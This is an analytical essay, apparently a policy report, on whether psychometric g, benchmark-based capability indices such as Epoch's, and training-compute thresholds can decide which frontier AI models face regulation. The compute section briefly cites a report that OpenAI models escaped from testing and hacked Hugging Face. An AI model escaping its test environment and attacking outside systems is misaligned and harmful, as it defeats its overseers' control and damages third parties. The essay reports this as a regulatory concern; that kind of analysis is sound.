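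In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, a modern relative of Thomson's model. As Burgoyne (2022) describes it, all mental tests draw on one pool of general processes, but only tests in the same area also share specialised ones. This explains why scores correlate positively and why similar tests cluster. According to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the general processes are mostly those that control attention, and g is a result of the overlap, not an ability in itself. Kovacs and Conway also used the theory to simulate test scores without a general ability, and a model with g at the top still fitted them.

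### Whether g is more than a summary

The statistician Cosma Shalizi made this point most forcefully in his essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Psychologists extract g by factor analysis, which summarises many correlated measurements by a few weighted sums of them. If all the correlations are positive, there must be a leading factor on which every test has a positive loading. That factor will usually account for much of the variance, too. Shalizi 1,000 times generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average.

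Shalizi then simulated a version of Thomson's model with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 people. In one run, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and the data passed a standard check for having only one factor. The average over a thousand repetitions was 29%. Shalizi concludes that factor analysis is good for summarising data but useless for showing what caused them. He also suspects that intelligence tests correlate partly because psychologists discard those that don't.

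*Is Psychometric g a Myth?* answers that last suspicion well. Carroll analysed 29 tests from a battery whose designers regarded g as a statistical artefact, and all the tests correlated positively with one another. In a study of twins and their families, participants took 42 tests from three separately designed batteries, and all 861 correlations were positive. Researchers extracted a g factor from each battery and could not statistically distinguish the three factors. This is evidence against the view that g is just a mixture of whatever a battery happens to include, although broad samples from one pool of abilities might also produce matching g factors.

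The post also offers evidence against Thomson's bonds. Brain damage can destroy one ability and leave intact another that normally correlates strongly with it, which is hard to explain if the two use many of the same elements. But the post concedes that both models account equally well for the correlations. It argues that g would be useful even if Thomson were right, just as a person's height is a good measurement even though it is the sum of the lengths of many bones.

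The correlations between test scores don't seem to be an accident of test design, as the defenders of g argue. Shalizi seems to be right that they don't reveal a cause, but he accepts that IQ may help predict college grades or salaries. A regulator who wants a filter needs only the prediction. Kovacs and Conway (2019) propose reading IQ as an index of specific abilities, and Thomson compared factors to an index of the cost of living. Governments can use a price index without believing that one force moves every price. But an index becomes a poor guide when somebody can deliberately change one component without changing the rest.

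### A general factor does not make a profile flat

A general factor describes how scores vary across a population, so any one person's abilities may still be very uneven. Spearman noted in a footnote that the best musician at the school was far from the top intellectually, but he said this didn't contradict his theory because a correlation is only a tendency. By 1927, he was even claiming that every normal person is "a genius at something".

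The one-factor model predicts how much a person's scores will vary across tests. If someone with exactly average g sits ten tests, each with a loading of 0.7, the specific part of each score has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.71. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This person's best score would therefore typically be about 1.1 standard deviations above the population average, and their worst about 1.1 below it.

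One general score can also be much more informative about some skills than others. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* cites a British study in which g at age 11 explained about 59% of the differences between pupils' mathematics exam results some five years later, but only 18% in art and design. A regulator's capability index could likewise predict skill at cyberattack well and skill at biology poorly. Anyone who proposes an index as a regulatory trigger should have to show how strongly it correlates with each dangerous ability.

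### Weaker correlations at high ability

A tier for frontier models applies at the top of the range, where the correlations between abilities may be weaker than elsewhere. Spearman gave twelve tests to two groups of children and found an average correlation of 0.78 among 22 children then classed as mentally defective, and 0.47 in the other group. He likened g to the coal that drives a ship, with each extra load adding less speed than the one before. The idea that tests correlate less among more able people is known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

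The evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns is mixed. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies from a century of research and found the predicted tendency. But *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* reports that only a little more than half of those studies directly confirmed the law, and describes the effect as not strong. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, followed British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The difference went in the expected direction at every age but was mostly too small to be statistically significant.

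*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. When researchers split the children by verbal reasoning, one component accounted for 43.6% of the variance in seven other tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. These figures correspond to typical loadings on that component of about 0.66 and 0.60.

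Even this much may not reflect how abilities are organised. In *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, Sorjonen and Melin (2020) produced the same pattern in a simulation only by letting something like illness or low motivation disturb some people's test scores more than others'. A faulty test set-up could produce the same pattern in AI models by lowering all the scores of a few models.

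Sample selection is probably the bigger worry for a drafter. Correlations shrink when everyone in the sample has similar ability, whether or not Spearman's law is true. In the 1960s the psychologist J. P. Guilford reported that up to a quarter of the correlations between diverse mental tests were indistinguishable from zero, but most of his subjects were university students. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* describes a later reanalysis that corrected for their narrow range of ability and for other distortions, after which all the correlations were positive. Similarly, pooling benchmark scores from weak and strong AI models will make a general score look more reliable than it is among frontier models alone. A rule should therefore use the loading for models near the proposed threshold.

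Statisticians can also test for diminishing returns directly. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* adds a g × g term to the statistical model. A negative coefficient on that term means that g matters less at higher levels of g. Anyone with scores from enough AI models could run the same check.

### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same thing, in the same way, in two groups. When it holds, two test-takers with the same underlying ability will get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to.

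One score can fail to measure the same thing even across groups of schoolchildren. Spearman reported that a set of spatial tests shared a large factor beyond g, the general factor, among 172 boys, but apparently none among 184 girls. He wondered whether the boys had acquired it by playing with mechanical things from an early age. If so, a high score might owe much more to practice among the boys than among the girls.

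Shalizi points out that people often make the mistake of trying to establish invariance by showing that a test predicts some outcome, such as exam results, equally well in both groups. The psychologist Roger Millsap and his colleagues showed that if two groups differ in the underlying ability and the test is unbiased, the formula that predicts the outcome should generally differ between them. Finding the same formula in both groups is therefore a reason to suspect the test.

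The difficulty is much greater when comparing people with machines. In one set of results that Spearman quoted, memory for digits correlated with g at 0.41 among schoolchildren, but a spreadsheet can hold millions of digits and has virtually no general intelligence.

AI models can break the human pattern in less obvious ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores from the first section were 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles. If both tests had loadings of 0.7 among people, they would correlate at 0.49. People as good as Gemini at the mathematics would average 0.49 × 1.99, or 0.98, on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 0.87, and only about one in 90 of them would do as badly as Gemini did. The loadings are invented, and the two tests had different human comparison groups, so this is only suggestive. But it would be unwise to assume that a model that scores like a mathematician on mathematics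 tests also has a mathematician's other abilities.

To show invariance, researchers would have to give the same tests to many people and many models. They would check that the same tests cluster together in both groups, that the loadings match, and that people and models with equal g get equal scores on each test. Without that evidence, human norms can still show how a model compares with people on one test, but human loadings should not be used to infer its score on another.

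### The chance of missing a dangerous skill

Suppose that researchers have estimated g and the loadings from a large set of AI models, so that nothing needs to carry over from people. Scores are now in standard deviations among models. A model has a g of 0.5, comfortably above average, and a dangerous skill calls for extra safeguards above a score of 1.5. Nobody has tested the model on that skill. If the loading of the skill is 0.9, the calculation goes as follows:

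1. The part of the score that comes from g is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
2. The specific part would have to supply the remaining 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05.
3. The standard deviation of the specific part is √(1 − 0.9²) = √0.19 = 0.436.
4. The model would therefore have to be 1.05 / 0.436 = 2.41 standard deviations above what its g predicts. On a bell curve the chance of that is about 0.8%.

The same steps for lower loadings give:

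| Loading | Score expected from g | Standard deviation of the specific part | Standard deviations needed | Chance of exceeding 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 2.41 | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.61 | 5.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 6.7% |

A lower loading reduces the model's expected score but raises its chance of crossing the line, because the specific part of the score varies more. At a loading of 0.6, that chance is 6.7%, the same as for a model picked at random, so learning this model's g would not have helped the regulator predict whether it crosses the line.

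A loading of 0.9 is optimistic by the standards of intelligence testing. The highest loading among the 29 tests Carroll analysed was 0.78, according to *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*. Shalizi says g typically describes around a third of the variance, which corresponds to a loading of just under 0.6.

The chances also add up over several dangers. If a regulator worries about five separate skills, each with a loading of 0.7 and the same cut-off, the chance that this model exceeds at least one of them is 1 − 0.946⁵, or about 24%. With loadings of 0.9 it would be about 4%. (Both figures assume that the skills share nothing but g. A group factor would make it likelier that a model exceeds several at once and less likely that it exceeds just one.)

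The regulator can reduce the risk by lowering the line on g, but the tier then takes in more models that lack the dangerous skill. Suppose the regulator allows a model just below the line at most a 1% chance of exceeding the cut-off on one dangerous skill. With a loading of 0.9, the line has to be at a g of 0.54, and about 29% of all models fall in the tier. With a loading of 0.7, the line has to be at −0.23, below the average model, and about 59% fall in the tier. Fewer than 7% of models have the dangerous skill in either case, so a tier that wide would suit only light duties.

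### Why the calculation is too kind to AI

These figures treat the specific part, a model's particular strengths, as random, but developers choose which skills to train. They have strong commercial reasons to make models good at programming, for example, and a model that is good at finding flaws in software can use the same skill to attack it.

Spearman saw a human version of this problem when data from Columbia University fitted his theory poorly. He thought this was because the students concentrated on the subjects that served their purposes. To find the natural correlations, he wrote, one must study pupils who meet in every subject "on relatively equal terms". AI developers are much more like the Columbia students, because they also concentrate on the abilities that serve their purposes.

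Practice also seems to raise people's scores on particular tests without raising g. A meta-analysis cited in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* found that when people retake intelligence tests, they gain most on the tests with the lowest g loadings. If training a model on one skill works similarly, it will barely change the model's general score.

Suppose the developer in the example trains the model on the dangerous skill and adds 1 to its score there, while g stays at 0.5. With a loading of 0.9, chance variation in the specific part now has to add only 0.05 more, and the probability of exceeding the cut-off rises from 0.8% to about 45%. With a loading of 0.7, it rises from 5% to about 42%. The high loading that made the general score look safe no longer gives any protection, because it described models whose developers had not deliberately trained them on the dangerous skill.

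Developers can also weaken a dangerous skill, for instance by removing certain biological texts from the training data, and then the calculation overstates the risk. Either way, the regulator needs to know what the developer trained the model to do, and g does not contain that information.

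## Checking how far AI benchmark scores move together

A general score can stand in for a dangerous skill only as well as the two correlate. Researchers have estimated such correlations by treating AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. In large mixed samples, the models' scores correlate even more strongly than people's test scores do, and one factor usually accounts for most of the variation. Some of this correlation comes from progress over time, since a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything. But a tier for frontier models has to sort models released within months of each other, and there is much less evidence about those.

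### One factor or several

In an early study, Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), including Andrew Conway of process overlap theory, analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks and identified three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance that the tasks shared, more than either of the other factors. It correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so the three factors were far from separate.

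David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found a strong general factor in a much larger sample, which covered 591 models and twelve tests. Ilić had already reported a general factor in 2023. In the 2024 study, the average correlation between tests was 0.73. The tests had an average loading of 0.81 on the general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to say that the factor measures achievement, not intelligence.

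Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this pattern to predict how models would do on other tasks. They compressed many benchmark scores into a few weighted sums, called principal components, and based their predictions on those. Ren and colleagues (2024) found that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability, so a developer could improve its safety scores just by building a more capable model.

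The studies from 2026 cover newer models and mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis to scores from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and attributes 75% of the variance to one factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) also finds a dominant factor among tests of creativity. That factor weakened only slightly, from 81.5% to 76.8%, when the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning. Either creativity has a general factor of its own, or one measure of reasoning captures only part of a model's general ability.

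*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most careful of these studies. Zhu fixed the hypotheses before analysing the data and reported those that failed. The data came from a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, in which only 96 configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu expected the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customers, to form a separate factor, but they did not do so by the rule chosen in advance.

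*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), also in the table, notes that a single component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human test batteries.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variance explained by the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2, one of them general | 65.6% of all variance |
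| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of all variance |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 1 | 81.5% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79.4% of all variance |

These percentages sound like strong evidence for a single ability, but they mostly restate the average correlation. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the first principal component accounts for

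share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

of the variance. For twelve tests with a correlation of 0.79 this gives 81%, very close to the 79.4% that Zhu found.

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Maimon and colleagues (2026) used a lenient rule and found eight in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu and the neuropsychological study used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than nearly all the factors in random data of the same size. With 96 configurations, a real but modest second factor can easily fail that test. A one-factor result therefore means only that the data don't clearly support a second factor.

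### How Epoch AI builds its index

A capability index turns this pattern into a number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) devised the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks, a common problem because developers stop reporting scores on old benchmarks once they become too easy. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

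The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

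Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation now estimates these numbers:

1. It collects benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, since scores near the extremes reveal little.
2. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that make the expected scores match the real ones. Models that took several benchmarks link them to each other. If models that do well on one benchmark fail another, the second must be harder.
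3. It stretches and shifts the scale to match the scores it has assigned to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The formula alone can't fix the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged.
4. It reports a 90% interval with each model's score.

Epoch AI estimates that ARC-AGI, the test of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, are equally difficult, at 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI, because 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966 and 1 / (1 + e^−0.966) is 0.72. The same model should score 59% on WeirdML. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML.

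Suppose an uneven model scores 59% on WeirdML but only 25% on ARC-AGI. The WeirdML score alone would imply a capability of 150, and the ARC-AGI score alone would imply 140. A simple least-squares fit to both gives about 141.8. (Epoch AI's own procedure weights scores somewhat differently and requires more of them.) The result is much closer to 140 because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so the same change in capability moves its expected score more. A model at 141.8 should score 43% on WeirdML, well below this model's actual 59%. If WeirdML tested a dangerous skill and a legal tier began at 145, the tier would miss this model.

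For most benchmarks the fit is much better than in this example. Ho and colleagues report that expected scores accounted for an average of 71% of the variance in real scores among benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% among those with more than 40. They also compared the index with a separate measure, the "time horizon" used by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks it can complete at a set success rate. The index accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of this horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. So the index seems to capture something that carries over to other tests.

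Such an index would be awkward to write into a law, though. Epoch AI says new results can slightly change the scores of models whose results have stayed the same. A model just below a legal cut-off could then enter the tier because somebody tested a different model. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. A law that used the index would need to fix the version and specify who may change the list of benchmarks.

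### Anthropic's version gives a different picture

Anthropic uses the same statistical approach with different data. According to a third-party page titled *Epoch AI*, the company's version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores from the two indices are not comparable.

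The choice of benchmarks can change how much progress a model appears to represent. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index. On Anthropic's version of the index, the model appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's benchmarks include more coding and more agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools, while scores at the top of Epoch AI's index depend mainly on mathematics.

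In the model's system card, Anthropic reports an upward bend in its index but says the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data or method. (Kaplan has since compared index trends with pretraining loss.) If drafters let each developer choose its own benchmarks, they would therefore get scores that look alike but mean different things. Outsiders also could not check a score that rests mostly on internal tests.

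### A second component that separates Claude from GPT

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for what the general score leaves out. He ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index, limited to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark he lists. This share is lower than in most of the other studies, perhaps because his benchmarks were more varied or because he had to estimate many missing scores.

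The second component was only borderline significant, but it is easy to interpret. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and doing simulated office work, and relatively poor at understanding video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic. The five lowest, including GPT-5, were all made by OpenAI.

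Burnham uses this result to distinguish two explanations of the general component. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so whatever improves a model at one improves it at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

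The difference matters a lot for regulation because in a deep world, a company could hardly build a model that is excellent at cyberattack and mediocre at everything else. In a contingent world it could, and today's correlations would exist only because no large developer has wanted to build such a model. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Anthropic's specialisation was fairly mild and may be fading. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index, a smaller gap than for earlier Claude models.

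### What remains among models of the same date

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the models. But Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover models with a wide range of release dates. Its example is METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put those two models in the same order.

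Looking only at frontier models can greatly lower the correlation between two benchmarks, even if the models and benchmarks themselves don't change. Suppose two benchmarks each have a loading of 0.88 on general ability in a mixed sample. They then correlate at 0.88², or 0.77, and the remaining 0.23 of each benchmark's variance is specific to it. If the standard deviation of general ability among the frontier models is a third of that in the full sample, the variance the benchmarks share falls to 0.77 / 9, or 0.086. The specific variance stays at 0.23, so the correlation falls to 0.086 / (0.086 + 0.23), or about 0.27.

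Kearns tried to remove the effect of scale by estimating how scores rise with it on a leaderboard of open models, then correlating the remaining differences in scores. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Frontier developers mostly don't publish model sizes, so Zhu used release date instead, which alone accounted for about half the variance in the general factor.

After this adjustment, the general factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu calculated both figures with three factors in the model, since a lone factor would have a share of 100% by definition. The fall of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With only one entry per model, the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%. Parallel analysis still found one factor in the adjusted scores, so the general factor reflects more than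 the passage of time, although nobody can yet say how much of it time explains.

Even the adjusted figures probably overstate how closely scores move together within a frontier tier. A sample corrected for date can still include small, cheap models and low-effort settings alongside the strongest models of the same month, and these two groups differ in nearly every skill. But Zhu acknowledges that the correction may remove too much, because newer models are better and release date tracks that improvement.

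Analysing only the leading models of one period would be more direct, but there are very few of them. Krakauer divided models into four periods and gave the first component's share of the variance in four benchmarks for each. It was 92% from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the following months and 64% from September 2024, when developers began to release models specialised in reasoning. The fall suggests growing specialisation, but the three figures come from only eight, seven and four models. Scores from four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variance. Krakauer calls the results provisional, and they are too weak to base a threshold on.

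The index also struggles to separate models at the top. Epoch AI published these estimates for three flagship models released within a month of each other in late 2025:

| Model | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 |

All three intervals overlap. A legal cut-off at 150 would have left out Claude Opus 4.5 by less than a tenth of a point, when the uncertainty was about three points either way. The highest and lowest of the three scores were about four points apart. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap is roughly three and a half months of progress.

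### Related models and popular skills

Factor analysis usually treats each test-taker as an independent data point, but AI models largely fall into a few families. A developer's successive models share data, code and training methods, and Krakauer points out that language models in general learn from overlapping internet text. A sample of several hundred models can therefore contain much less information than its size suggests.

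Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If a sample has n models in families of m, and a fraction ρ of the variance lies between families, it is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent models. A hundred models in ten families of ten, with a ρ of 0.8, would be worth about 12. The numbers are invented, but they show why a correlation from hundreds of models may really describe the habits of a dozen developers. If another developer pursued a different mix of skills, the old correlation might not apply to its models. Zhu dealt with part of the problem by repeating the analysis with one entry per model instead of one per effort setting. This still counts successive models from the same company as unrelated.

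The benchmarks are not a random sample of skills either. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used, which is reasonable for an index of general progress, but developers also have the strongest reasons to improve the skills these benchmarks test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong factor it finds as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

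Ho and colleagues checked for a cruder problem, that developers may train their models for particular benchmarks. They compared models' estimated capability on benchmarks for which at least one major developer had published results with that on benchmarks for which none had. It was slightly higher on the first group, by about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how models would do at skills that developers neglect, because a benchmark that no company reports may still test a skill that every company wants its models to have.

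According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the organisation added 34 to build a separate cyber index. One of the few in the original study was Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Ho and colleagues note that most models' scores on it were near the bottom. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it. A benchmark can't distinguish models that all score near the bottom or near the top, and Cybench went from too hard to too easy for the leading models in a short time.

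Some skills also follow the index much less closely than others. Epoch AI found that its index had a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks it compared, but the lowest was 0.46. At that level, a model's rank on the index would account for only about a fifth of the variation in its rank on the benchmark. Each of these benchmarks also contributes to the index, which tends to raise the correlations. A regulator can't assume that a dangerous skill nobody has measured follows the index as closely as the benchmarks at 0.90.

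### Why a strong factor may still be enough for a filter

Defenders of a general score can reply that a wide sample is the right one for a filter, because a filter only has to separate models that deserve testing from the many that don't, rather than rank the leading models.

Zhu's results support this. In one test, Zhu held back each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. Their plain average accounted for 77% of the variance. Using three factors instead raised this only to 81%, and made the predictions worse under some statistical methods. Release date and measures of scale alone accounted for 46%. So one general score works well for skills similar to those the benchmarks already cover, and a more detailed profile adds little.

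The same figures show that the filter works poorly when models have similar general scores. If the general score accounts for 77% of the variance in a skill, its loading is about 0.88, and the specific part has a standard deviation of about 0.48. Assuming the specific parts are independent and follow a bell curve, a model whose general score is 2 standard deviations higher than another's will also be better at the skill more than 99% of the time. If the gap is only a quarter of a standard deviation, that falls to about 63%, not much better than chance.

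A low cut-off on a general index can thus exclude weak models with reasonable confidence, if nobody has trained them specially for the dangerous skill. A high cut-off, meant to catch only the few most dangerous frontier models, would depend on differences between models that the index can barely measure and that predict particular skills poorly.

Anyone proposing such a filter could test it the way Zhu tested the work-related benchmarks. They would leave the dangerous skill out of the index, predict it from the remaining benchmarks, and check the errors for models near the proposed line. Leaving out all of one developer's models each time would be better still, because it would show whether the prediction holds for a company with different priorities. Zhu's benchmarks included no dedicated tests of cyberattack or biological weapons, so the results don't show whether such a filter would work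 for either skill. For cyberattack, Epoch AI's 34 additional benchmarks would be a good place to start.

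## Testing training compute and pretraining loss as triggers

A capability index can't be calculated until a model has been tested, but a developer knows training compute and pretraining loss early enough to change its plans. This matters because a model can do damage before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's own models had escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

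An early number is useful only if it picks out the right models. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on their own models that allow a rough check of whether compute and loss do this.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that compute was the most suitable measure for picking out general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. One of its attractions is that developers can calculate it with a simple formula. For an ordinary language model,

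training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes. During training, processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so it already knows whether the model will probably exceed each threshold.

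Because training compute also tracks cost, a company that can pay for an enormous training run can usually pay for safety tests too. A compute threshold therefore exempts most small firms without a separate rule about company size. The threshold is also fairly hard to cheat, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it normally ends up with a worse model. If the tier depended on a test instead, the developer could make its model fail on purpose with almost no downside.

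The main objection to using training compute as a trigger is that it misses models that deserve testing. It also measures danger badly, but that matters less because Heim and Koessler wanted it to serve only as a filter.

### Getting stronger without a bigger training run

Better algorithms are the most serious problem for a fixed line, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, and would soon fall below the EU's line as well. At roughly this assumed rate, lowering the line tenfold would gain a legislature only about two years.

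Distillation can also produce a capable model whose training compute falls below the line. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 30 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is well below either line. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 10²⁵ operations. The EU counts compute spent on synthetic training data, so the small model's total there is 1.18 × 10²⁵, just enough to put it in the tier. Drafters can therefore do a lot about distillation by changing which compute counts, without moving the line.

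Reinforcement learning is harder to account for with the counting rule. The EU and California both include its operations in the total, but count each one the same as any other. If reinforcement learning adds more ability per operation than pretraining, the total will understate the abilities of the models that had the most of it.

The training compute total excludes compute used to run the model after training, which a user can increase by letting the model reason for longer or try again. If a model breaks into a certain network on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the true chance would be lower. But an attacker needs only one success and can usually recognize it, so the same model may be much more dangerous when used by someone with a large budget.

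A defender of compute thresholds has a good answer to most of these objections. The developers with the largest training runs also have the best algorithms and do the most reinforcement learning, so a new dangerous ability should appear first in a very large model and only later in smaller ones. A high compute threshold would then cover the first models with that ability and give the regulator some time to prepare for its spread.

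### What Anthropic disclosed about its own models

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, published evidence against that defence. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion; backslashN, 2026). Many took considerably fewer. These figures include reinforcement learning and other later training.

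According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that better algorithms accounted for much of the recent progress. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he now thinks several of them probably took less than 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler are right that an outsider can verify compute, but only with records from the developer or its cloud provider. Without those records, even a careful estimate can be wrong by a factor of three, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

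A trigger at 10²⁶ therefore misses most of a leading developer's new models, including some at the frontier. If Anthropic has trained one model above that threshold, it is still a frontier developer under California's law and has to follow its published risk framework. But the law's duties for individual frontier models would not cover the models below the threshold. The projection Maldonado cites, of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027, may be too high if other developers have become similarly efficient.

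The disclosure doesn't specify how much compute the very largest models used. McCandlish said "most" and named no models. Nesov points out that this is consistent with more than 10²⁶ operations for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and probably for Opus 5.5. If so, the threshold did catch the most powerful models, and compute still gave some early warning.

The warning might not last long, though. Nesov considers a case in which Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods developed since then have tripled what each operation achieves. In that case, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with 10²⁶ operations and fall outside California's law, which covers only models that took more than that. These are guesses about unpublished numbers. Anthropic's statement also covers only the models it has released, and the company has no access to other developers' figures.

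### A lower line, or a different total

Anthropic's remedy is to lower the compute threshold. It called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, as IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Asking for a rule that would weigh heavily on itself is some evidence of Anthropic's good faith, although the company also advertises its efficiency by making this argument.

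A line at 10²⁵ would also capture more harmless models. That seems acceptable if the rules apply only to large developers and impose light duties. But if training becomes three times as efficient every year, the lower line will have the same problem in about two years. McCandlish himself thinks that regulators should also look at what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

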